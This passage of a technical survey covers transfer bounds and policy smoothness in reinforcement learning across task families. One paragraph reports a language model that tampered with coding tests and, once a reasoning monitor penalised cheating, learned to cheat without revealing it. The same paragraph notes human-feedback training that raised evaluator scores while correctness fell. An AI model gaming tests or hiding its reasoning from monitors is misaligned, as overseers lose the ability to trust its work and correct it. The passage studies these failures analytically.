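Now suppose $\pi$ is optimal for the source context $c$ and the learner runs it at the target $c'$, where the optimal policy is $\pi'$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, split the loss into three differences:

$$V^{\pi'}_{c'}-V^{\pi}_{c'}=\big(V^{\pi'}_{c'}-V^{\pi'}_{c}\big)+\big(V^{\pi'}_{c}-V^{\pi}_{c}\big)+\big(V^{\pi}_{c}-V^{\pi}_{c'}\big)$$

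Each outer bracket is the difference in one policy's value between the two tasks, so it is at most $Ld$. The middle bracket compares the two policies on the source task, where $\pi$ is optimal, so it is never positive. The transfer loss is therefore at most $2Ld$.

This argument doesn't depend on which actions $\pi$ and $\pi'$ choose, so it holds even if they choose different actions in every state, as they do in the grid from the first section. In that grid, $L_r=5$ and $L_p=0$, so $L=50$ at $\gamma=0.9$. For the policy trained at $c=0.01$ and run at $c=-0.01$, the bound is $2\times50\times0.02=2$, while the true loss is 0.74.

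The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose two levers both give a reward of 0.5 in the source task, so always pulling the left one is optimal. In the target task, the left lever gives $0.5-\delta$ and the right one gives $0.5+\delta$. Each reward has changed by only $\delta$, but a learner that keeps pulling the left lever gets $2\delta$ less than the optimal reward at every step.

Trained policies are rarely exactly optimal. If $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on the source task, the middle bracket is at most $\varepsilon$ and the loss is at most $2Ld+\varepsilon$. The bound of Tao and colleagues instead multiplies the policy's loss on the source task by 19 at $\gamma=0.9$. For tasks that share their states, it multiplies $2Ld$ by a further $1/(1-\gamma)$. Unlike the bound above, it also covers pairs of tasks with different state sets.

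For a physical system, the guarantee can still cover only a very narrow range of tasks. Suppose random bumps spread the cart's next velocity evenly over a range 0.2 wide. At a speed of 3, changing the friction by $d$ shifts that range by $3d$, so the probabilities differ by $30d$ in total and $L_p=30$. The reward doesn't depend on friction, so $L_r=0$. With rewards of 0 or 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 1,350 even after halving. The bound is below the highest possible value of 10 only when the two frictions are within 0.004 of each other. The change from 0.10 to 0.15 in the first section is more than ten times that limit.

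### How much of the looseness is avoidable

Part of the problem is that the usual proof counts the same probability more than once. Suppose $L_p d=0.1$, so that in one step the two tasks can send up to 5% of the probability to different states. The proof adds another 5% at every step, so the total reaches 100% after 20 steps and keeps growing, even though probability that has already separated can't separate again. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two tasks still share, which after 20 steps is at least $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

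With rewards between 0 and 1, the shared part earns rewards that differ by at most $L_r d$, and the rest earns rewards that differ by at most 1. Adding this up over time limits the change in a fixed policy's value to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-L_r d}{1-\gamma\,(1-L_p d/2)}$$

The following figures are for $L_r=L_p=1$ and $d=0.01$.

| $\gamma$ | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma (halved) | Lobel and Parr |
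|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.5 | 33.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5,005 | 835 |

The new bound never exceeds the highest possible value, and Lobel and Parr prove with a two-state example that no smaller bound can hold. In one task, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step. In the other, the same state gives a reward of $1-L_r d$, and at each step the agent moves with probability $L_p d/2$ to a state with no reward. The difference in value between the two tasks equals the bound.

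As $d$ shrinks, the formula approaches the halved simulation lemma, so for very similar tasks nobody can lower $L$ without knowing more about the tasks than these constants. However, this result concerns the value of a fixed policy. The transfer loss in the two-state example is zero because the agent has no choices to make.

### Using Wasserstein distance

For the cart without noise, $L_p$ is infinite under total variation. Wasserstein distance avoids this if the value function is smooth across states. Suppose the value changes by at most $K_V$ per unit of distance between states. By the duality from the previous section, the sum over $p_c-p_{c'}$ is then at most $K_V L_p d$, where $L_p$ is now the transition constant under Wasserstein distance. The rest of the derivation stays the same, and

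$$L=\frac{L_r+\gamma K_V L_p}{1-\gamma}$$

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) proves this bound for a task and a simplified model of it learned by a neural network. The bound holds without a limit on the size of rewards.

To find $K_V$, consider two states in one task at distance $\delta$. Their rewards differ by at most $K_R\delta$, and the same action leads to next-state distributions at most $K_P\delta$ apart. So $K_V$ has to cover the difference in reward plus the discounted difference in what follows: $K_V=K_R+\gamma K_P K_V$, or

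$$K_V=\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}$$

This requires $\gamma K_P<1$. MDPs with finite $K_R$ and $K_P$ are known as Lipschitz MDPs.

Gelada and colleagues show that this $K_V$ holds for the optimal value function, whether or not the optimal policy is smooth across states. A state's optimal value is the highest of its action values, so if each action value changes slowly across states, the optimal value does too. Where the best action switches, the two actions have equal value, so the optimal value doesn't jump.

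The same fact extends the transfer bound to Wasserstein distance. If $\pi$ is optimal at the source, its value there is $V^*_c$. We can then derive the bound by assuming only that $V^*_c$ is smooth, both to compare the two tasks' optimal values and to compare the values of $\pi$ on the two tasks. The loss is again at most $2Ld$, no matter how abruptly the policy changes across states or tasks.

If $L_r$, $L_p$, $K_R$ and $K_P$ are all 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, then $K_V$ is 10 and $L$ is 100, the same as before. If the dynamics bring states closer together, with $K_P=0.5$, $K_V$ falls to about 1.8 and $L$ to about 26.

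### Dynamics that amplify small differences

If $K_P$ rises to 1.1, $K_V$ becomes 100 and $L$ becomes 910. If $K_P$ rises to 1.2, $\gamma K_P$ is 1.08 and the formula gives no bound, because differences between states grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

Asadi and colleagues bound this growth in prediction error. If each step adds an error of at most $\Delta$ and the dynamics stretch existing errors by a factor of at most $K$, the error after $n$ steps is at most $\Delta(1+K+\dots+K^{n-1})$. For $\Delta=0.01$ and $K=1$, the bound is 0.1 after 10 steps and 0.3 after 30. With the same $\Delta$ and $K=1.2$, it is 0.26 after 10 steps and 11.8 after 30. The bound is exact for some linear systems.

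Ordinary tasks can break the condition. Asadi and colleagues describe a gridworld with an obstacle in which $K$ is 2. When two agents in neighbouring cells both try to move the same way and a wall stops only one of them, they end up two cells apart. With $K_P=2$, the formula for $K_V$ works only if $\gamma$ is below 0.5, but the value function in such a grid is still Lipschitz for larger $\gamma$. Different cells are at least 1 apart and values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the true $K_V$ is at most 10.

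The condition also depends on how we measure the distance between states. Suppose two carts start at the same position with velocities 0.1 apart, and each moves by its velocity in one step. With friction 0.10, their positions are then 0.1 apart and their velocities 0.09 apart. If the distance between states is the position gap plus the velocity gap, it grows from 0.1 to 0.19, so $K_P$ is at least 1.9. If velocity counts ten times as much as position, the distance is 1.0 both before and after the step, and $K_P$ is 1. But a change in friction also affects velocity, so this weighting raises $L_p$ from 3 to 30. If the reward changes gradually with position instead of jumping, with $K_R=1$, then $L$ is 2,700. This bound is very loose, but it covers a cart without noise, for which total variation gives no useful bound.

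No such rescaling helps with a pole balanced upright, whose tilt multiplies at each step until it falls, but the policy can help. A controller that pushes against the tilt brings neighbouring tilts back together, and Gelada and colleagues show that one can calculate $K_V$ from the motion under the policy instead of from the raw dynamics. If the optimal policy stabilises the pole strongly enough, its value function is smooth even though an uncontrolled pole amplifies every error.

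Gelada and colleagues call the condition $\gamma K_P<1$ "relatively strong", and note that it is unnecessary if episodes end after a finite time. The sum that gives $K_V$ then has a finite number of terms, but it can still be very large. With $\gamma K_P=1.08$ and $K_R=1$, $K_V$ is about 14 for episodes of 10 steps and about 27,000 for episodes of 100.

### Policies that aren't optimal, and their gradients

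A fixed policy that is far from optimal doesn't inherit the smoothness of $V^*_c$. If it switches abruptly from a good action to a bad one, its value jumps. Sabbioni and colleagues therefore assume that the policy's action distribution also changes by at most $L_\pi$ per unit of distance between states. They replace $K_V$ with

$$\frac{K_R(1+L_\pi)}{1-\gamma K_P(1+L_\pi)}$$

and prove that the policy's return is Lipschitz in the context. With $K_R=K_P=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this constant is 10 for a policy that acts the same way everywhere, and 110 for $L_\pi=0.1$. For $L_\pi=0.2$ there is no guarantee. The formula assumes that a policy's reactions always push states further apart, so it penalises the controller that stabilises the pole as much as one that destabilises it.

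This assumption is unnecessary for nearly optimal policies. If a policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of $V^*_c$ in every state, the policy can vary arbitrarily sharply, and this adds at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ to the change in value.

Sabbioni and colleagues also prove that the policy gradient is Lipschitz in the context. This gradient is the direction in which training moves a policy's parameters to raise its return. If two tasks have close enough contexts, and the gradient isn't close to zero, a training step that improves the policy on one task also improves it on the other. They use the result to motivate a system that learns how large each training step should be from a range of tasks. The system takes in the current policy, its gradient and the context, so it has a better chance of working on new tasks if similar contexts give similar gradients. On their minigolf test,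 it reached the best possible return in about 10 training steps, even though the theorem doesn't apply there because the rewards jump.

### Tasks that differ only in their rewards

If all the tasks share the same transitions, $L_p$ is 0 and only the milder term in $L$ remains. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) builds a transfer method on this case. It describes each step by a vector of features $\phi$, such as the kind of object the agent just picked up, and each task by a vector of weights $w$ that gives the worth of each feature. The reward is the inner product $\phi\cdot w$, so $w$ serves as the context.

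The method works with action values. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. With rewards of this form,

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

where the successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature under $\pi$. They don't depend on $w$. Once a learner has stored them for an old policy, it can find out what that policy would earn on a new task by calculating one inner product.

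Generalised policy improvement then combines the old policies. In each state, the learner looks up the value of every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest value. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every old policy from every state. To see why, suppose the learner makes one such choice and then follows whichever old policy is best from there. This is at least as good as following any single old policy throughout, and the same argument applies at every later state. If the stored action values are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

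The bound on the transfer loss follows from this. Reusing the optimal policy of a solved task $j$ on a new task $i$ loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\delta$ is the largest difference between their rewards. This is $2Ld$ again, with $L_p=0$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\delta$ is at most the length of the longest feature vector, $\phi_{\max}$, times the distance between the weights. The combined policy is at least as good as the policy from the nearest solved task, so its loss is at most

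$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert+\varepsilon\Big)$$

If $\phi_{\max}=1$ and the action values are exact, the bound is 20 times the distance at $\gamma=0.9$ and 200 times at $\gamma=0.99$. With changing transitions and all constants equal to 1, the corresponding figures were 200 and 20,000. Barreto and colleagues point out that a learner can guarantee good performance on every task in a region by solving enough tasks that balls around them cover the region. They also suggest storing a new policy only when its task is far from the tasks of the policies already stored.

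The bound holds even if the agent reuses only the nearest policy, so it doesn't reflect any gain from combining policies. For example, an agent with one policy for collecting red objects and another for collecting blue ones might switch between them on a task that rewards both.

In the first test, an agent walked through four rooms containing 12 objects of three kinds and tried to reach a goal. The reward for each kind was a random number between −1 and 1 that changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The method earned more than twice the average return of an earlier technique for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as learning without transfer. These returns include learning on each new task, so they don't measure zero-shot transfer alone. The bound was too loose to predict such results. With the test's discount factor of 0.95, it allows a loss of 8 even when a solved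 task is at distance 0.2, while an episode offers at most 13 rewards of at most 1 each, spread over many steps.

In their other test, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them. Its performance on the other eight improved as it trained. The features were the negative distances to the 12 targets, and the weights for each task were 1 for its own target and 0 for the rest. With these weights, any two tasks were $\sqrt2$ apart, whether their targets were neighbours or on opposite sides. The bound in terms of weights is therefore the same in both cases, but the bound in terms of $\delta$ is smaller for neighbouring targets, because they give similar rewards from every position. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), uses the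 largest difference in reward directly.

### Lipschitz RMax: transferring a limit on value

The learner in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues, 2020) transfers value bounds instead of policies. It trains on a series of tasks and uses the earlier ones to work out the most that each action could be worth in the new one, so that it can skip actions that can't be good.

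The method extends RMax, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002. RMax treats an action in a state as unknown until the agent has tried it a set number of times. It gives unknown actions the highest possible value, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it seeks out unknown ones. This optimism ensures that the agent doesn't overlook a good action, but also makes it spend a lot of time on bad ones. Any lower starting value that is still at least as high as the action's true value would save time.

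#### The bound

For a new task $c'$ and an old task $c$, Lecarpentier and colleagues first measure how much the two differ at a single state and action:

$$D(s,a)=|r_{c'}(s,a)-r_c(s,a)|+\gamma\sum_{s'}V^*_c(s')\,\big|p_{c'}(s'\mid s,a)-p_c(s'\mid s,a)\big|$$

$D$ gives more weight to differences in transitions when they involve valuable states. If two tasks differ only in transitions that involve states with zero value, $D$ can be zero, so it is a pseudometric rather than a metric.

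The differences that the agent may meet later matter too, so the total difference $g$ solves a fixed-point equation:

$$g(s,a)=D(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p_{c'}(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}g(s',a')$$

This equation has the same form as the one for optimal action values, with $D$ in place of the reward. So $g(s,a)$ is the largest discounted total of differences that any policy could accumulate, starting with action $a$ in state $s$. The equation for $g$ has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it.

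The optimal action values of the two tasks differ by at most $g(s,a)$. The proof applies the same split as the simulation lemma to each round of planning. Swapping the roles of the tasks gives another valid bound, and the method uses the smaller of the two. As before, the two optimal policies may be completely different.

If the reward and transition assumptions hold, with rewards between 0 and 1, $D$ is at most $\big(L_r+\gamma L_p/(1-\gamma)\big)d$ everywhere, and $g$ is at most $Ld$. But $g$ can be much smaller. Suppose two tasks differ at only one state, where $D=0.2$, and the agent can pass through that state only once, three steps from now. With $\gamma=0.9$, $g$ is $0.9^3\times0.2$, or about 0.15. Counting the worst difference at every step would give a bound of 2. Lecarpentier and colleagues prove a similar local bound for any fixed policy, so one can also bound the transfer loss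 without counting differences that the agent will never encounter.

For each old task, the old optimal value plus $g$ is an upper bound on the new task's optimal value. The learner uses the lowest of these bounds, or $1/(1-\gamma)$ if that is lower.

#### Working with incomplete knowledge

Calculating $g$ exactly would require full knowledge of the new task, which the learner doesn't yet have. The learner instead uses its estimates for actions it knows in both tasks and adds a margin for error. Where it doesn't know an action in one of the tasks, it assumes the largest difference that any possible task could produce. It updates the limits whenever it has tried another action often enough.

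At first, this caution can make the limits useless. With $\gamma=0.9$, the largest possible difference at a single state and action is $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)=19$, but no value can exceed 10. Tasks within a real family differ much less than that. In a gridworld, for example, no task teleports the agent across the board. If a designer knows that no two tasks in the family differ by more than 0.1 at any state and action, $g$ is at most about $0.1/(1-0.9)=1$. An action with an old value of 2 then has a limit of about 3 instead of 10, before the agent has taken any steps in the new task.

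The learner can also estimate this maximum distance from the tasks it has seen, but those must include the two most different tasks in the family. If the family has five equally likely tasks, the learner needs 17 draws to be 95% sure of having seen both.

#### Why transfer can't hurt, with high probability

Transfer does harm when old knowledge leads the learner to avoid something good. The method of Song and colleagues starts training from the values of the most similar source states, and Lecarpentier and colleagues give an example in which this slows learning. An agent walks down a corridor to a fork, where the reward was on one side in the old task and is on the other in the new one. The agent starts with the old values, so it keeps turning the wrong way, and the longer the corridor, the longer it can take to correct this.

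Lipschitz RMax starts from an upper bound on each action's value instead of an estimate. As long as the bound is correct, the learner never underestimates the best action and so doesn't rule it out. The bound never exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the guarantee on how many samples the learner needs is never worse than RMax's. The guarantee improves with every action whose bound is clearly below the optimal value of its state, because the learner doesn't need to explore that action. If the old tasks are too different from the new one, the bounds stay at their maximum and the learner starts from scratch.

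The guarantee is probabilistic because it relies on estimates of rewards and transitions. It also depends on any maximum distance the designer sets. If that distance is too small, the upper limit on an action's value can fall below the true value, and the learner may then never try the best action.

#### The gridworld test

The main test used an 11×11 grid. The agent started in the centre, and only three cells in the upper right corner gave rewards. Each task had its own rewards for these cells, between 0.8 and 1, and its own probability that the agent would slip and make a different move. Lecarpentier and colleagues drew 15 tasks in a row from a set of five and ran each for 2,000 episodes of 10 steps. They repeated the experiment 10 times.

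The experiments compared Lipschitz RMax with plain RMax and with MaxQInit, which limits each action's value to the highest it had in any earlier task. This limit is safe only if the set of tasks is finite and the learner has already seen enough of them. Lipschitz RMax began to benefit from transfer at the second task, and MaxQInit at the 12th. Using the lower of the two methods' limits worked best.

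Within a task, the returns of Lipschitz RMax were high at first because the limits steered the agent towards regions that had given high rewards before. As the agent explored those regions, their limits fell below those of places it hadn't tried, so it explored those places and received little reward. After ruling them out, it settled on the optimal policy. Returns can therefore fall during training even under a guarantee of "no negative transfer".

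A smaller maximum distance made learning faster. Lecarpentier and colleagues tried values as low as 0.1 and saw no harm, although 0.1 wasn't certain to be valid because the reward for a goal cell could differ by up to 0.2 between tasks. In a separate test on two 4×4 grids, the learner used the maximum distance set by the designer less and less as it explored, because its own estimates became tighter. In a maze with two equally likely layouts, the version that estimated the maximum distance for itself did best. Six draws are enough to be 95% sure of having seen both layouts.

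All of these environments are small, and the method is practical only in small ones. It keeps a separate entry for every state and action, and each time an action becomes known in a state, it solves two planning problems for every old task, plus one more. On the 11×11 grid with 14 old tasks, that can mean about 14,000 planning problems for one new task. The measure $D$ also compares probabilities state by state, so it is as unsuited to the cart without noise as total variation is.

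The test didn't meet the conditions of the theory either. The learner treated an action as known after 10 tries, but reaching the accuracy that the proof assumes would take about 100,000. Lecarpentier and colleagues checked the estimates after 10 tries and found that they weren't accurate enough. The high-probability guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover these experiments, and the lack of negative transfer in them is an empirical result.

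## When the optimal policy varies smoothly and when it jumps

The guarantees so far concern values. They and the $2Ld$ bound on the loss from reusing an old policy hold however much the optimal policies of two tasks differ. A learner that predicts a policy from the context or embedding also needs the optimal policy to vary smoothly, because its error bound, $(\hat L+L_*)\,\delta$, includes the rate $L_*$ at which the optimal policy changes.

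### A jump from rewards and a jump from transitions

In the grid from the first section, the reward at horizontal position $x$ is $cx$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c$ positive, an agent in the centre gets a return of about $36.9c$ if it goes right at once, $33.2c$ if it first moves up or down, and $29.0c$ if it first moves left. When $c$ is negative, left and right swap places. The optimal value is therefore continuous in $c$ but has a corner at $c=0$, where the best action flips.

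Ingebrand and colleagues give a second example, in which the transitions change. An agent can collect a reward of 1 in a lower room or 10 in an upper room, but to reach the upper room it must cross a treadmill running against it. The agent should go up if it is faster than the treadmill and down otherwise.

They place the switch where the two speeds are equal, but discounting moves it slightly. Suppose the agent covers one cell per step, the treadmill is one cell long and runs at speed $v$, and the reward of 1 is available immediately. Crossing takes $1/(1-v)$ steps. At $v=0.5$ the upper reward is worth $10\times0.9^2=8.1$. At $v=0.95$ it is worth 1.2, and at $v=0.96$ only 0.7. The best route changes at about $v=0.954$, where both routes are worth 1, so the optimal value is again continuous at the switch.

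Ingebrand and colleagues think most task families look like this, with long stretches where the optimal policy changes gradually or not at all and a few isolated jumps. They grant that one can contrive exceptions but say they haven't met any in practice. In such a family, $L_*$ is infinite overall but may be finite on each stretch. If it is, the interpolation bound works when the new task and the nearest training task lie on the same side of every jump.

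### Why ties cause jumps

Both switches happen where two actions tie. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu proves that ties have this effect in general. If a reward function makes at least two, but finitely many, actions optimal in some state, then for any rule that picks one optimal action per state, arbitrarily small changes to the reward can make the rule pick a different action.

The obvious way to prove this would be to alter the reward and trace the effect on the optimal action values $Q^*$. Xu works backwards instead. Add a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the value of a tied action that the rule did not pick, tapering off to nothing at the other tied actions. Then solve the equation for optimal action values for the reward that would produce the new values:

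$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The first term has changed by at most $\varepsilon$ and the second by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the reward has changed by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. But the favoured action is now the only optimal one, so the rule must pick it.

Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If a policy spreads its probability equally over $m$ tied actions and one becomes the only optimal action, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is $(m-1)/m$. That is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten.

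The optimal policy is continuous in the reward if every state has a single best action, both for the given reward and for all rewards close to it. With a finite set of actions, this means that small enough changes to the reward don't change the optimal action in any state.

The negative result covers all possible changes to the reward, but a particular task family may not include the changes that make the optimal policy jump. In the grid, once the agent has reached the right-hand wall, pressing against the wall, moving up and moving down are equally good for every positive $c$. A policy that always presses against the wall therefore doesn't jump as $c$ varies over positive values. A jump is unavoidable when the family passes through a tie and the optimal actions on one side differ from those on the other.

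### What the theorems establish about language models

Xu developed this theory to explain erratic behaviour in language models trained by reinforcement learning. For such a model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The vocabulary and the length of the text are finite, so the conditions of the theorems hold automatically.

The proofs therefore cover the exactly optimal policy of a language model. One result concerns incomplete rewards, such as a reward that checks only whether the final answer is correct, so that many ways of writing the answer tie. If, in some state the model reaches, a tied action would do better than its current behaviour on the missing part, such as a requested format, the model's policy is not optimal for the complete reward. Xu also proves that an arbitrarily small, suitably chosen bonus can break a tie in favour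 of the wanted action.

The claim that real failures are examples of these jumps is an interpretation. In one case that Xu discusses, an OpenAI model learned to pass coding tests by tampering with them. Researchers then penalised it whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model solved more problems honestly, but it also learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning. Its strategy changed, but the theorem concerns arbitrarily small changes in reward, and Xu acknowledges that nobody knows how large this one was. In another case, training on human feedback raised the scores human evaluators gave by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. A policy that drifted gradually towards whatever impresses evaluators would produce the same figures.

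Xu also experimented on a 72-billion-parameter model, using separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. Two training runs differed only in a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet the resulting models scored quite differently on safety and human-values tests. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also had a large effect. However, Xu doesn't say how much the modification changed the rewards and reports no repeat runs with the rewards unchanged, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some of the difference. Xu lists training noise among the factors the theory leaves out, and describes the work as lacking systematic empirical validation.

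### When a jump is cheap and when it is costly

Near a tie between two actions, both are almost optimal, so a learner that reuses the policy from a neighbouring task loses little, in line with the $2Ld$ bound. An agent that learned to cross the treadmill at $v=0.95$ and still tries to cross at $v=0.96$ collects 0.7 instead of 1. The loss grows with distance from the tie, and at $v=1$ the same agent walks on the spot forever and collects nothing.

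A different problem arises when a network outputs an action as a continuous function of the context, because it can't follow a jump in the optimal action. For example, a vehicle may have to steer at least 1 unit to the left or right to clear an obstacle. As the obstacle moves from one side of the road to the other, the best steering switches from $+1.2$ to $-1.2$. Both actions work near the switch, but their average, 0, steers the vehicle into the obstacle. If the network's output changes by at most $\hat L$ per unit of context, it needs a range of contexts at least $2/\hat L$ wide to go from $+1$ to $-1$, and the vehicle crashes throughout that range. A larger $\hat L$ allows a narrower range but can't eliminate it.

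Tang and Hauser measured this effect in *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018). They computed optimal trajectories for many versions of a problem, trained networks to predict the trajectory for a new version, and had a feedback controller follow the prediction in simulation. In one problem, a motor swings up a pendulum, which can finish at any of three upright angles a full turn apart. Near the point where the best final angle switches, an ordinary network predicted a final angle between two of these, which is not upright.

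Their alternative sorts the training trajectories into clusters, trains a separate network on each, and trains a classifier to choose among the networks. If the classifier makes a mistake near a boundary, the result is a trajectory from the other family, which is only slightly suboptimal and still works.

| Model for the pendulum | Prediction error | Successes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.046 | 717 |
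| Separate networks, clustered by final angle | 0.030 | 998 |
| The same, after further joint training (best of three variants) | 0.026 | 969 |
| Separate networks, ten automatic clusters | 0.051 | 1,000 |

The model with the highest prediction error never failed. Joint training reduced the error but caused more failures, because averaging near a boundary lowers the typical error but produces trajectories that don't work. Prediction error on held-out tasks is therefore a poor measure of how well a policy predictor handles jumps in the optimal policy.

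In the pendulum problem only the starting state varies, so the jump is across states. Tang and Hauser also varied the task by having a quadcopter avoid a sphere whose position and size changed. As conditions changed, the best path switched from above the sphere to below it, and the ordinary network predicted a path through it. At their deepest point, its paths were on average 0.315 units inside the sphere, compared with 0.043 for the separate networks. Without an obstacle, both methods succeeded in all 1,000 trials.

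Policies learned by trial and error for a simulated dart-throwing robot arm show the same pattern. In *Learning Parameterized Skills*, da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2012) trained the arm on 60 targets around a room, each with its own policy of 37 numbers. As the target moved, these numbers varied smoothly along one surface for targets on the left and another for targets on the right, with a jump for targets directly overhead. Their method uses a classifier to choose the surface, then predicts the 37 numbers from the target's position. Some of the smoothness may come from the training procedure, since they started the search for each new policy from policies already found for other targets.

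### A margin between the best and second-best action

One way to rule out jumps is to stay away from ties. The margin in a state is how much better the best action is than the runner-up. *Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination* (2024) defines it as

$$\Delta(s)=Q^*(s,a^*)-\max_{a\neq a^*}Q^*(s,a)$$

where $a^*$ is the best action in $s$. A move of $d$ in context changes each action value by at most $Ld$ and so narrows this gap by at most $2Ld$. The best action therefore stays the same as long as

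$$d<\frac{\Delta(s)}{2L}$$

In the centre of the grid at $c=1$, the margin is 3.7 and $L$ is 50, so the optimal action is guaranteed to stay the same for contexts within 0.037 of $c=1$. It actually stays the same down to $c=0$.

Requiring a margin in every task means that the family must leave out some tasks if the best action in a state is to vary. Suppose the contexts fill an interval and a state has a margin of at least $\Delta$ at every one of them. Moving across the interval in steps shorter than $\Delta/(2L)$ never changes the best action, so the policy in that state is the same for the whole family and there is nothing to predict. If two tasks have different best actions in a state, both with margin at least $\Delta$, the difference in value between those actions must change by at least $2\Delta$ from one task to the other, so the contexts must be at least $\Delta/L$ apart.

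With such a gap, the policy in that state has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L/\Delta$ under total variation. If the grid family includes only contexts with $|c|\ge0.1$, the smallest gap in the centre is 0.37 and the bound is about 136. The true constant is 5, because the policy changes completely between $c=-0.1$ and $c=0.1$, which are 0.2 apart.

### Entropy regularisation

Another way is to change what counts as optimal. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to a temperature $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The best policy for this modified reward is a softmax:

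$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

Here $Q$ includes future bonuses. Actions with nearly equal values get nearly equal probabilities, so changing which one has the highest value has little effect.

To find the Lipschitz constant, suppose each action value changes at some rate $v_a$ between $-1$ and 1. Differentiating the softmax shows that the probability of action $a$ changes at the rate $\pi_a(v_a-\bar v)/\tau$, where $\bar v$ is the probability-weighted average rate. The sum of the absolute changes is largest when every rate is 1 or $-1$. If the actions with rate 1 have total probability $p$, then $\bar v=2p-1$. Together these actions gain probability at the rate $2p(1-p)/\tau$ and the others lose it at the same rate, so the sum is $4p(1-p)/\tau$, which is at most $1/\tau$, with equality when $p=1/2$. The total absolute change in the probabilities is therefore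 at most the largest change in any action value divided by $\tau$, and the total variation distance is at most half of that. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that $1/(2\tau)$ is also the smallest possible constant when changes in values and probabilities are measured in the same norm. Many earlier papers had used $1/\tau$.

The remaining step is to bound how fast the regularised action values change with the context. For changes in reward, Xu proves that the constant is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same as without regularisation. Two papers on mean-field games also cover changes in transitions. In these games, the context is the distribution of a large population, to which each player responds. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds a constant that does not depend on the temperature, as long as the temperature stays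 above some minimum. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) needs no such minimum in its setting. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the policy change faster with the context only through the factor $1/(2\tau)$.

The drawback is that the softmax policy sometimes chooses worse actions. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard bound on the resulting loss, with a short proof. The softmax policy maximizes the reward plus the entropy bonus, so on that sum it does at least as well as the policy that is optimal for the true reward. Its true reward can therefore be lower by at most the difference between the two policies' bonuses. With $|A|$ actions the entropy is at most $\log|A|$, so the total discounted loss is at most $\tau\log|A|/(1-\gamma)$. *A Unified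 Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) finds the same trade-off for teams of agents, with sensitivity proportional to $1/\tau$ and loss proportional to $\tau\log|A|$.

In the grid, with four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the policy's Lipschitz constant is at most $25/\tau$ and the loss is at most $13.9\tau$. At $\tau=1$ the loss bound is 13.9, which is large compared with the best value of 36.9 at $c=1$. At $\tau=0.1$ the loss is at most 1.4, but the bound on the Lipschitz constant rises to 250, so it does not limit how much the policy can change between contexts more than 0.004 apart.

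For any single task, the trade-off is better than this. Müller and Cayci prove that the loss shrinks exponentially in $1/\tau$, at a rate that depends on the task. For example, if two actions differ in value by 0.4, the softmax at $\tau=0.1$ picks the worse one 1.8% of the time and loses 0.007 on average. Halving $\tau$ doubles the Lipschitz constant but makes the loss about 50 times smaller. However, a family that contains a tie also contains tasks with every small margin between the action values. At each temperature, a margin of about $1.3\tau$ gives an average loss of $0.28\tau$, so the worst loss over the family is still proportional to $\tau$.

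Language-model training commonly penalizes departures from the starting model, which smooths the policy in the same way. Xu's experiment used a penalty strength of 0.001, at which the bound allows the policy to change completely when action values change by only 0.002.

### Concave values for continuous actions

Steering angles and motor torques vary continuously, so the best action can shift gradually instead of switching. It does so if the action value has a single, sufficiently sharp peak. Suppose that, in every state, the slope of $Q^*_c(s,a)$ with respect to $a$ falls by at least $\mu$ for each unit that $a$ increases. This is strong concavity. Suppose also that the slope at any fixed action changes by at most $L_a d$ between contexts a distance $d$ apart. At the old best action the slope was zero, so in the new task it is at most $L_a d$ in size. Moving towards the new peak removes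 at least $\mu$ of slope per unit, so

$$|a^*_{c'}-a^*_c|\le\frac{L_a}{\mu}\,d$$

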